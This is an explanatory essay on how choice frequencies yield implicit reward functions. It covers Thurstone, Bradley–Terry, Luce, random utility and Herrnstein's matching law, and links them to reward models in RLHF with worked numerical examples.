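# Choice probabilities and implicit reward functions: from psychology and neuroscience to learning from human comparisons

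## How a reward function can be inferred from choices

Preference learning means inferring how much someone values each option in a set from the choices they make. An analyst sees only which option the person chose each time, and looks for numbers, one per option, that would explain those choices. Psychologists have done this since 1927 and economists since the 1970s. AI developers now use the same equation to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its output.

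In *The Nature of Preferences*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes asking two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The question of which poem is better has no factual answer, but a reader can still choose between them. Suppose a reader chooses a hundred times, on separate days and with no memory of earlier choices, and picks poem A over poem B 73 times. The choice probability of A over B, written P(A over B), is then about 73%.

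A choice probability is the frequency with which a chooser picks an option from a given set when the same choice recurs. Recent machine-learning papers sometimes use another name for it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use the term "conditional preference distribution" and note that it corresponds to the choice probability of the classical models. Sensory neuroscientists instead use "choice probability" to mean how well the firing of one neuron predicts an animal's decision.

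To get from the frequency to a score, the analyst first turns it into odds. Odds of 73 to 27 come to about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. This logarithm, the log-odds, has no ceiling or floor, and it changes sign when A and B change places: an even contest has log-odds of 0, and B's log-odds against A are −1. A difference between two numbers behaves in just this way. So the analyst can give each poem a score r, its reward, and require that r(A) − r(B) equal the log-odds of A over B. The same calculation run backwards, from scores to frequencies, gives the logistic curve:

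P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

| Reward difference, r(A) − r(B) | Odds of A over B | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The first point of reward adds 23 percentage points to A's share of the wins, and the fourth adds only 3.

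Together the scores make up an implicit reward function, which assigns a number to each option. Nobody observes these numbers; the analyst infers them because they would explain the choices. Psychologists call them values or scale values, and economists call them utilities. In the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo tells students to treat "utility" in choice models as the same thing as "reward" in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

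The equation has an older form, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Each option has a positive strength, equal to exp(r), and A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Strengths of 2.7 and 1 give 2.7/3.7, which is 73% again. With more than two options, dividing each option's strength by the sum of all the strengths gives the softmax rule.

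This arithmetic doesn't require the reader to carry a score for each poem in their head. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, a 2020 theoretical study of the softmax rule, distinguishes the claim that people behave "as if" they chose by the rule from the claim that a process in the brain actually produces choices that follow it. Choice frequencies alone can support only the "as if" claim.

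### A prediction that can fail

With two poems, the scores only restate the data, because a single frequency determines a single difference. A third poem, C, makes the model testable. Suppose that B also beats C 73% of the time, and that the reader has not yet compared A with C. Then r(B) − r(C) is about 1, so r(A) − r(C) must be about 2, and the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. If the model is right and the reader compares each pair a hundred times, the observed figure will usually be within about nine points of 88%, so a result of 70% would be good evidence against the model.

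The number of such predictions grows quickly with the number of options. Fang and colleagues point out that n options have n(n−1)/2 pair probabilities, and the model has only n−1 free numbers with which to match them. Ten poems make 45 pairs but have only nine free score differences, so 36 of the frequencies could in principle differ from the model's predictions.

The exact shape of the curve makes little difference here. Koyejo notes that an analyst may replace the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. The two 73% results then lead to a prediction of 89% instead of 88%, a difference few experiments could detect. The prediction depends mainly on an assumption both curves share, that differences add up along a single line. This assumption implies that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often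 as the higher of those two rates.

Rock–paper–scissors breaks this rule, and no set of scores can reproduce it. A reader of poems could break it too, for instance by judging each pair on the quality on which the two poems differ most. There is also evidence that people's choices depend on how they contrast the options. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues write in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* that cognitive scientists have models of these context effects, but that researchers in preference learning have used simplified variants of Bradley–Terry because the better models are too hard to compute.

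An analyst who fits the model to choices that violate it will still get scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove what those scores are: the ones whose predicted choice probabilities lie closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

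The fitted scores depend on which pairs the analyst compares and how often. A reader might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. If the analyst collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting scores are identical and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the analyst never compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. A good fit to the collected comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the model will predict other comparisons correctly.

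When the choices do follow the rule, fitting works. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) treats the rater as having a hidden probability distribution over outcomes and choosing between any two in proportion to their probabilities. The best-fitting reward is then the logarithm of that distribution, plus a constant. In a simulation with a known distribution and many ranked pairs, a small neural network recovered the distribution's shape.

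### What choices cannot fix

Choices cannot determine the leftover constant, because only differences between scores enter the equation. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for poems A, B and C give exactly the same predictions as 102, 101 and 100. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a negative reward does not mean that the reader disliked the poem. Analysts pick a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero or setting one option's score to zero. When people compare answers only within the same question, as they usually do in language-model training, each question can have its own constant. We then cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether a poem with a score of 3 is better than a recipe with a score of 1.

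Choices also leave the unit of reward open. Many versions of the equation include a further number, the inverse temperature β, which sets how strictly choices follow reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

At β = 0 the reader chooses at random, and as β grows the reader comes to take the better option almost always. The choice frequencies depend only on the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, or halving the noise in the choices. The 2022 paper *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* notes the same equivalence between rescaling the rewards and changing the temperature.

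Suppose one reader prefers A to B 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time. The second reader may care twice as much about the difference, or may care equally and judge with half as much noise. Both explanations predict the same frequencies, so analysts usually set β to 1 or fix the size of the noise by convention.

Noise in a reader's choices lets the analyst infer the size of the differences in reward. A reader who never wavered would choose A over B every time and B over C every time, so the analyst would learn the order of the poems but not the size of the gaps between them. Some uncertainty remains even with infinite data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue which reward functions stay indistinguishable in that case, both for comparisons and for other sources such as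 expert demonstrations.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues argue that it matters only if the reward functions that fit the data differ in which behaviour is best. Adding a constant to every option's reward never changes which option is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 study of RLHF, applies this to sequences of actions. If the raters see everything relevant and choose by the softmax rule, their choice probabilities fix the total reward of each sequence up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best way to act. The probabilities may not fix the reward of each step, because different step rewards can add up to the same totals. The unit of reward matters more than the constant when someone weighs reward against another quantity, such as a second person's reward.

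### Reward models

Three poems need only three scores, but a chatbot can produce an unlimited number of texts, and people will compare very few of them. Developers therefore train a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that takes a text and returns a score, even for texts that no one has compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and trains it on pairs of answers labeled with the one a person chose. The training penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the logistic curve gives to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. RLHF then uses the reward model in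 place of a person. A language model that can already follow instructions writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Applying the equation to a reward model also assumes that pooled choices can be treated like one person's. The reader of the poems was one person making the same choice repeatedly, whereas a reward model typically learns from the combined choices of many paid raters. A frequency of 73% can come from one reader who wavers, or from a hundred readers of whom 73 always prefer A. The equation gives a reward difference of 1 in both cases, but in the second case this measures how much the group agrees, not how strongly any one reader prefers A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from 2026, warns that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting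 score depends on how the developer sampled the raters and combined their judgements.

### Which field the idea came from

Lambert lists the fields that converged in RLHF as philosophy, psychology, economics, decision theory, optimal control, reinforcement learning and deep learning, but not neuroscience. This list doesn't support one account of the method's history, which holds that learning from preferences originated in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and decisions. That account has some initial appeal because, as Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) write in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, findings in animal learning, psychology and neuroscience inspired many core ideas in reinforcement learning.

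The idea of inferring a reward function from choices has origins in several fields. Mathematical psychologists were the first to turn frequencies of choice into a scale of value. The word "reward" came from the study of animal learning, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to work on conditioning. Those experimenters mostly controlled the food and predicted the choices, whereas a reward model infers rewards from choices. Economists developed methods for estimating hidden utilities from what people choose, and the 2026 survey for economists identifies the preference model in RLHF as their binary logit, a standard model of a choice between two options. Cognitive neuroscientists inferred values from behaviour and then looked for brain activity that rises and falls with them.

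Because these fields share an equation, a resemblance between two papers is poor evidence that one led to the other. Even teaching materials confuse the history; Koyejo's slide on past choice models, for example, credits the psychologist Duncan Luce with the title of a paper by the economist Daniel McFadden. Better evidence comes from what the researchers who developed the method cited and reused. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward function to human comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and attributed their equation to Bradley and Terry and to a choice rule from Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. Those citations identify the source of the equation, but they do not settle where the wider idea of training an agent on inferred rewards came from. Neuroscience could have influenced that idea by another route.

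## 1927 to 1977: choice frequencies become a scale of value

Psychologists first developed this way of scoring options to measure sensations. Nineteenth-century experimenters asked people to lift two weights and say which was heavier, and found that the same person gave different answers about the same pair on different trials. They used this inconsistency to estimate the smallest difference a person could notice. The Chicago psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone used the same inconsistency in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) to work out how far apart two objects lie on a mental scale. His method also worked for objects such as handwriting samples, whose quality has no physical measure.

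### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone supposed that each object evokes an inner response in the person inspecting it, and that the person picks the object with the larger response. The response to any one object fluctuates, so a handwriting sample that usually seems the better of two will sometimes seem the worse. Thurstone called this response the "discriminal process" and let readers think of it as "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical", because the law didn't depend on which it was.

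Each object has a scale value S, which is the response it evokes most often, and a dispersion σ, which is the standard deviation of its responses around S. Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of objects that makes the responses to each object follow a normal distribution. This definition is still testable, because a spacing that produces a normal distribution for one object might not do so for another.

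The law follows from a standard fact about normal distributions. If two responses are normal, the difference between them is normal too. Its average is S₁ − S₂, and its standard deviation depends on both dispersions and on r, the correlation between the two responses within a single judgement. Object 1 wins whenever the difference comes out above zero. The analyst converts the observed frequency of wins into x₁₂, a number of standard deviations: 0 for 50%, 0.61 for 73%, 1 for 84%. Then

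S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The correlation r can be positive or negative. It is positive when, for example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples. It is negative when one sample looks unusually fine and makes the other seem worse by contrast.

Nobody can solve the law in this general form. If every pair has its own correlation, each new frequency brings a new unknown with it, and the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In Case I the correlation is the same for all pairs, and an analyst needs at least five objects, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. In Case V the correlation is zero and all the dispersions are equal. The common dispersion then serves as the unit of the scale, and the law shrinks to

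S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". He expected a version in which the dispersions differ a little to be more useful.

Poem A beats poem B 73% of the time, so under Case V x is 0.61 and A leads B by 0.87 dispersions. B leads C by the same amount, so A leads C by 1.73 dispersions. Dividing by 1.4142 gives 1.23 standard deviations, which means A should beat C 89% of the time. The logistic curve predicts 88%. Even an experimenter who already knew the first two frequencies exactly would need about four thousand comparisons of A with C to tell the two curves apart, if the gap of one percentage point had to equal two standard errors.

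### From weights to attitudes

Thurstone's formula requires only that a judge can say which of two objects has more of some attribute. The attribute does not need a physical measure such as grams, so the formula applies to excellence of handwriting as well as to heaviness. Educational researchers were already scaling handwriting and school compositions from comparisons, and Thurstone pointed out that Case V supplied the theory their procedure lacked.

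Measuring attitudes required a second change. The law describes one observer who judges the same pair many times, which is practical with weights but not with opinions, because people remember what they said. In Case II, Thurstone replaced the single observer with a group in which each person judges each pair once. This adds the assumption that the group's responses also follow a normal distribution. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe for handwriting if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Developers of reward models rely on the same substitution when they pool many raters' choices.

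Thurstone soon applied the method to social questions. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he used Case V to scale a group's preferences among nationalities. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalls spending "many months" on the problem before he found the equation, and describes applying it to the relative seriousness of offences. In a 1931 study, 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, compared 13 kinds of delinquency in pairs and said which deserved the harsher punishment. About a week later they watched a film about a gambler's life and made the comparisons again, so Thurstone could compare the scale values before and after.

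### Bradley, Terry and Zermelo

Case V gives one equation for each pair, and real frequencies rarely satisfy all the equations at once. Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 73 of 100, but A beats C in only 80 of 100. No set of scores reproduces all three results, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing a compromise.

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a way to estimate each option's strength, p, in the model that now carries their names. They used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same model and estimation method in 1929, as a way to rank players from the results of a tournament.

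The likelihood is the probability of the whole data set under the model, and it is a product of one factor for each of the three pairs. If P is the model's probability that A beats B, then A's 73 wins and 27 losses against B contribute the factor P⁷³(1 − P)²⁷. The analyst takes the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum, and finds the strengths at which the slope of this sum is zero. At those strengths, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number, which is 153 for A, 100 for B and 47 for C.

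No formula gives the strengths directly, so Zermelo found them by repetition. The analyst starts with any positive strengths and updates each one as follows:

new p(A) = A's wins / [100 / (p(A) + p(B)) + 100 / (p(A) + p(C))]

The two 100s are the numbers of times A was compared with B and with C. If every strength starts at 1, the denominator is 100 for each poem, and the first round gives strengths of 1.53 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.47 for C. After further rounds, and rescaling so that B's strength is 1, the strengths are about 2.26, 1 and 0.44. The fitted model then predicts that A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% and A beats C 84%, against observed frequencies of 73%, 73% and 80%. A's expected wins are 69 + 84 = 153, which matches its observed total of 73 + 80, as the fit requires.

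Zermelo proved that the procedure reaches a single best answer, but the data must include some upsets. If A had won every comparison, raising its strength would always make the results more probable, and the estimate would grow without limit. Chess federations use the same curve in the Elo rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. Developers who train a reward model by minimising the average of −log P also use maximum likelihood, with a neural network in place of a list of strengths.

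### Luce's axiom and the ratio rule

Bradley and Terry assumed their formula, but in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) the psychologist Duncan Luce looked for a plausible condition on choice frequencies from which such a formula would follow, for any number of options. His condition, the choice axiom, relates choices from a large set to choices from a smaller set inside it. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) state it in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, the probability of choosing an option from the large set equals the probability that the choice falls anywhere in the smaller set, times the probability of choosing that option from the smaller set alone. For example, a reader picks poem A out of three with the same probability as if they had first narrowed the choice to A and B and then picked A.

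The ratio rule follows in four steps, provided that no option beats another every single time.

1. Take two options, a and b, and any set S that contains both. By the axiom, P(a from S) = P(a over b) × P(a or b from S). In the same way, P(b from S) = P(b over a) × P(a or b from S).
2. Divide the first equation by the second. The shared factor cancels, so the odds of a against b in S equal their odds as a pair. S could be any set, so adding or removing other options never changes these odds. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
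3. Pick one option, z, as a yardstick, and let v(a) be the odds of a against z, so that v(z) = 1. In the set of all options, the odds of a against b equal the odds of a against z divided by the odds of b against z, which is v(a)/v(b). By step 2, the same odds hold in every set that contains a and b.
4. Within S, then, each option's probability is proportional to its v. The probabilities must add up to 1, so P(a from S) = v(a) / (the sum of v over all options in S).

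If readers choose poem A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, then setting C's value to 1 gives B a value of 2.7 and A a value of 7.3. A reader who chooses from all three at once should therefore choose A 66% of the time, B 25% and C 9%.

The values are always positive, so each one is the exponential of some number r. Writing v(a) = exp(r(a)) turns the ratio rule into the softmax rule:

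P(a from S) = exp(r(a)) / (the sum of exp(r) over all options in S)

This step only relabels the values, so it adds no new claim about behaviour. The exponential matters only when someone measures reward separately from choice, as experimenters on the matching law later did by counting the food an animal received. They could then ask whether choices were proportional to reward or to its exponential.

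Later work examines what happens without Luce's side conditions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop the requirement that every option is sometimes chosen. They prove that a chooser who obeys the axiom then acts as if first keeping only the best options according to a fixed preference, then choosing among them by the ratio rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that real data sets rarely include every possible set of options, or even every pair. They give a condition for the rule that applies to whatever sets the analyst has.

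### Why the rule also carries Shepard's name

In a 1957 paper in *Psychometrika*, Roger Shepard modelled the mistakes people make when they learn a separate response for each of several stimuli, such as a name for each shade of a colour, and sometimes give one stimulus the response that belongs to another. He treated the stimuli as points in a psychological space and gave each pair a weight that fell exponentially with the distance between them. To get the probability of confusing one stimulus with another, he divided the pair's weight by the sum of the weights for all the possible responses.

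The arithmetic is the same as for the poems. Suppose that two other shades lie at distances of 1 and 2 from the one on display. The three responses have weights of exp(0), exp(−1) and exp(−2), so the person gives the correct name 67% of the time and the two wrong names 24% and 9%. Under the softmax rule, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same percentages. The name "Luce–Shepard rule" joins Luce's ratio to Shepard's exponential. But Shepard's exponent was a distance between stimuli, so his paper is a source for the form of the equation and offers little on how to infer what people value.

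Psychologists of the time moved easily between studying choices and studying confusions. In 1957, Frank Clarke proposed a "constant-ratio rule" for confusions between speech sounds, which matches the ratio rule that Luce derived for choices. Luce's model later became a standard tool for analysing confusions, under the name "similarity choice model".

### Random utility

Luce's axiom constrains choice frequencies, while Thurstone's law describes a hidden process that might produce them. The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak connected the two in 1960, according to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976). Economists call Thurstone's process a random utility model. Each option has an average utility plus a random term, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest total at that moment.

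McFadden explains why this appealed to economists, who usually assume that people have stable preferences. A population whose members have different but fixed utilities can produce the same choice frequencies as one person whose utilities change from one choice to the next, so economists can use the model without assuming that anyone's preferences change.

Random utility still rules out some patterns. Suppose most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Any single ranking of the three poems can agree with at most two of these preferences, so if everyone chooses by a ranking, the three frequencies can't add up to more than 200%. No random utility model can produce frequencies of 73% each, because they add up to 219%. A mixed population can produce frequencies of 60% each, which add up to 180%, although Luce's rule can't. Block and Marschak found the general conditions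 for three and four options, and McFadden and Marcel Richter later extended them to any number.

Block and Marschak also proved that some random utility model can produce any choice probabilities that follow Luce's rule, but their proof didn't identify the model. The psychologists Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found one in which the random terms are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, also called the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof, which we can picture as a race between alarm clocks.

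We can write each random term as −ln Y, where Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time with an average of one hour. An option's utility is then r − ln Y = ln(v/Y), where v = exp(r), so the option with the highest utility has the smallest Y/v. Dividing Y by v also divides the average wait by v, so Y/v is the waiting time for an alarm that rings at an average rate of v per hour. The chooser takes the option whose alarm rings first. Each alarm's chance of ringing first is proportional to its rate, so the probability of choosing option a is v(a) divided by the sum of all the v's. Alarms with rates of 7.3, 2.7 and 1 again give poem A a 66% chance of being chosen.

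Economists could now estimate a hidden utility from ordinary data on people's choices. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) models average utility as a weighted sum of measured attributes, such as the cost and duration of a journey. The analyst estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and can then predict demand for an option that has not yet been offered. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that he had drawn on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

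### When Thurstone's and Luce's models coincide

Thurstone had chosen the normal distribution provisionally. He suggested that others try different shapes, and thought that finding the best fit by experiment might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. Yellott observes that if Thurstone had chosen the double exponential, he would in effect have discovered Luce's axiom. Few people knew of that distribution in 1927, and it became prominent in statistics only the following year.

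The random terms affect a choice between two options only through their difference. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown in 1957 that a model of Thurstone's type agrees with Luce's rule for pairs exactly when this difference follows a logistic curve. Yellott proved that the double exponential isn't the only distribution that produces a logistic difference. Models with different distributions for the random terms can therefore predict the same frequency for every pair, and choices between pairs can't distinguish such models.

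Adding a third option removes the ambiguity if the random terms are independent and share one distribution. Yellott considered experiments in which people choose from every pair of three options and also from all three together. Under those assumptions, only the double exponential distribution agrees with Luce's rule in such an experiment. Yellott notes that without independence there is "no hope" of identifying the distribution from choices.

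Models that disagree about pairs can still be hard to tell apart. Yellott discusses a model that the ethologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which each option has a threshold and a fluctuating level of excitation determines the choice. If the excitation lies between the two thresholds, the animal takes the option with the lower one. If it exceeds both, the animal picks at random, and if it reaches neither, the excitation varies until it reaches at least one. For pairs, this is equivalent to a random utility model whose utility differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The table applies all three models to a series of poems, each of which is chosen over the next 73% of the time.

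| Steps between two poems | Luce (logistic) | Thurstone's Case V (normal) | Dawkins (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 96% |

Dawkins had collected a large amount of data on choices between two options, and according to Yellott all three models fitted it very well. The models differ most, in relative terms, in how often they predict the weaker option will win. When two poems are four steps apart, the weaker one should win 1.8% of the time under Luce's rule, 0.7% under Case V and 4.3% under Dawkins's model, but measuring such low rates takes many comparisons between very unequal options. Having people choose among all three original poems would help a little to distinguish Case V from Luce's rule, since Case V predicts that they choose poem A 69% of the time and Luce's rule predicts 66%.

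Yellott also found a simpler principle that leads to Luce's rule. Suppose a person is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If each drink is replaced with ten identical copies and the person still takes only one, it seems reasonable that the total chance of taking coffee should stay the same. Among Thurstone-type models with independent random terms, only the double exponential model guarantees this, so any such model that satisfies the principle also satisfies Luce's axiom.

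### The problem of similar options

The drinks example multiplies every option equally. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that Luce's rule gives implausible predictions when only one option gains a near-copy. Rodríguez's lecture notes on the logit model illustrate this with the now-standard choice between a train, a red bus and a blue bus.

Suppose commuters split evenly between a train and a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Commuters don't care about the colour, so those who prefer the train should still take it, and we would expect 50% on the train and 25% on each kind of bus. Luce's rule predicts a third for each. The odds between the train and the red bus were 1 to 1 before the repainting, and the axiom requires them to stay the same, so the repainting raises the buses' predicted combined share from 50% to 67%. With nine colours of bus, the train's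 predicted share would fall to 10%.

Changing the shape of the curve doesn't solve the problem, as McFadden shows with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Offered any two, people choose each half the time. Offered all three, they choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. To explain the choice from three, a model that uses only the options' average utilities has to give the pony a higher utility than a bicycle. It then wrongly predicts that people will choose the pony over a single bicycle more than half the time. The argument, which draws on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, applies equally to Case V and Luce's rule.

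Similarity can also mislead an analyst who collects only pairwise choices. Suppose a reader chooses poem A over poem B 50% of the time, and chooses A*, a copy of A with one spelling mistake corrected, over A 99% of the time. Luce's rule then predicts that the reader will choose A* over B 99% of the time, although correcting a spelling mistake should hardly affect the choice between two different poems.

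Thurstone's general formula can account for this through the correlation r. A reader in the mood for A will also be in the mood for A*, so the two responses rise and fall together and the difference between them barely changes. If the value of A* is higher than that of A by a tenth of a dispersion, A* will be chosen 99% of the time when r is 0.999. If its value is higher than that of B by the same amount and r is zero, it will be chosen only 53% of the time. A frequency of 99% can therefore come from a large difference in value or from a tiny difference between nearly identical options, and Case V treats both as a large difference. A correlation that is the same for every pair changes only the unit of the scale. The scores are distorted when some pairs are more alike than others, as roboticists found after 2020 when they asked people to compare robot trajectories.

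If each pair of options has its own correlation, the model again has more unknowns than equations, as Thurstone found in 1927. Economists reduced the number of unknowns by tying the correlations to attributes they could measure. In one model McFadden describes, people differ in how much weight they give to each attribute. Two bicycles share most of their attributes, so a person who values one highly will usually value the other highly too. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and offered a practical way to estimate a model whose normally distributed random terms can be correlated. Until then, such models had required too much computation. McFadden had judged them impractical for more than four options, whereas Luce's rule needs only a sum and a division.

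In 1972 Tversky proposed a different theory, called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks one feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The process repeats until one option remains. In the commuters' case, "is a train" and "is a bus" might be equally important, and colour almost irrelevant. Half the time the commuter picks "is a train" first and takes the train. The other half, the commuter picks "is a bus" first, which leaves both buses, and colour then decides between them. The train is therefore chosen 50% of the time and each bus 25%. If the options have no features in common, the theory reduces to Luce's rule. The theory became prominent enough to get its own heading in the review of research on choice in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977).

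Luce assessed the axiom in a 1977 survey titled "The choice axiom after twenty years". He acknowledged that many experiments had shown its conditions to be delicate, but thought that economists and sociologists could reasonably accept it as an approximation because they needed simple assumptions for building larger theories. In a passage that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote, he wrote that perhaps its greatest strength was "as a canon of probabilistic rationality", meaning a standard for how a consistent but variable chooser would behave. Evidence that people violate the axiom does not refute it as a standard, but this defence gives less support to anyone who uses the axiom to infer what people actually value. Luce had also warned in 1959 that a reliable test would need very large samples. The test compares ratios of choice frequencies, which become erratic when people rarely choose one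 of the options.

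## 1961 to 2005: animal choices modelled by reward history

An analyst applying Luce's rule to poems has to infer each poem's value from the choices alone. Psychologists studying animals could also count the food each option had produced, and from 1961 they used these counts to predict how often an animal would choose each option. By 2005 neuroscientists were predicting each individual choice from the rewards and choices before it.

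### Herrnstein's pigeons

In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement* (1961), the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein describes an experiment in which three hungry pigeons could each peck a red key on the left or a white key on the right. Some pecks gave the bird four seconds' access to grain. A separate timer for each key made food available after intervals of varying length, and the food then waited until the bird's next peck at that key. Psychologists call this a variable-interval schedule. Pecking faster brings little extra food, because the timer determines when food becomes available, but the longer a bird ignores a key, the more likely food is to be waiting there.

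Herrnstein changed the average intervals while keeping the combined supply at one reward every 1.5 minutes. Intervals of 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, for example, put two thirds of the food on the first key, and intervals of 1.8 and 9 minutes put five sixths of it there. Each condition ran for between 16 and 45 sessions, and Herrnstein analysed the last five. A key's share of the pecks never differed from its share of the food by more than about 8%. This is the matching law, which we can write with R for the number of rewards an animal obtains from an option:

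P(A over B) = R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)]

The matching law has the form of Luce's rule, with obtained reward in place of value. Luce's rule can be tested only with three or more options, but the matching law has no adjustable parameters, so data from a single pair of keys can refute it. Herrnstein doesn't seem to have taken the equation from Luce, whose book had appeared two years earlier. The 1961 paper cites eight works, all on animal learning.

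The matching law relates an animal's choices to the rewards it obtains, which themselves depend on those choices. A pigeon that pecks at only one key gets all its food from that key, so it satisfies the law however much food the other key would have provided. Herrnstein's result is informative because his pigeons used both keys.

It also depended on a penalty for switching keys: for 1.5 seconds after each switch, no peck could produce food. In sessions without this delay, two of the birds got about 66% of their food from one key but gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein suggested that food arriving just after a switch had rewarded switching itself, which made the birds divide their pecks more evenly between the keys.

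Herrnstein explained matching by proposing that a pigeon pecks at each key at a rate proportional to the food from that key, without needing to compare the keys. Dividing one key's pecks by the total cancels the constant of proportionality and gives the matching law. Herrnstein saw that earlier experiments with one key or lever weakened this account, because the rate of responding had not risen in proportion to the food.

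### Baum's generalised law

Later experimenters often found what Herrnstein's birds had done without the delay: animals chose the richer option less often than the law predicts. Psychologists call this undermatching. In 1974 William Baum proposed a more flexible equation, in which C is the number of times the animal chooses an option:

C(A) / C(B) = b × [R(A) / R(B)]ᵃ

The exponent a is the sensitivity to reward, and b is a bias towards one option that the rewards don't explain, such as a preference for the left-hand key. Setting both to 1 gives back the strict law. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into

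ln[C(A) / C(B)] = a × [ln R(A) − ln R(B)] + ln b

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A over B, so Baum's law makes the choice probability a logistic function of the logarithm of the reward ratio. The logarithm of the food corresponds to the score r, and the sensitivity a to the inverse temperature β.

Suppose A provides three times as many rewards as B and the animal has no bias. Strict matching gives odds of 3 to 1, so the animal chooses A 75% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the odds are 3 to the power 0.8, or about 2.4 to 1, and A's share falls to 71%.

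| Reward ratio, A to B | Sensitivity 1 (strict matching) | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% | 63% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 85% | 75% |

A sensitivity of about 0.8 is typical of animal experiments, according to *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, a study of how people divide their time between social partners. Saito, Katahira and colleagues (2014) cite fitted values from 0.44 to 0.91 in *Bayesian deterministic decision making*. If Herrnstein's two birds had no bias, their sensitivities without the switching delay were about 0.4 and zero.

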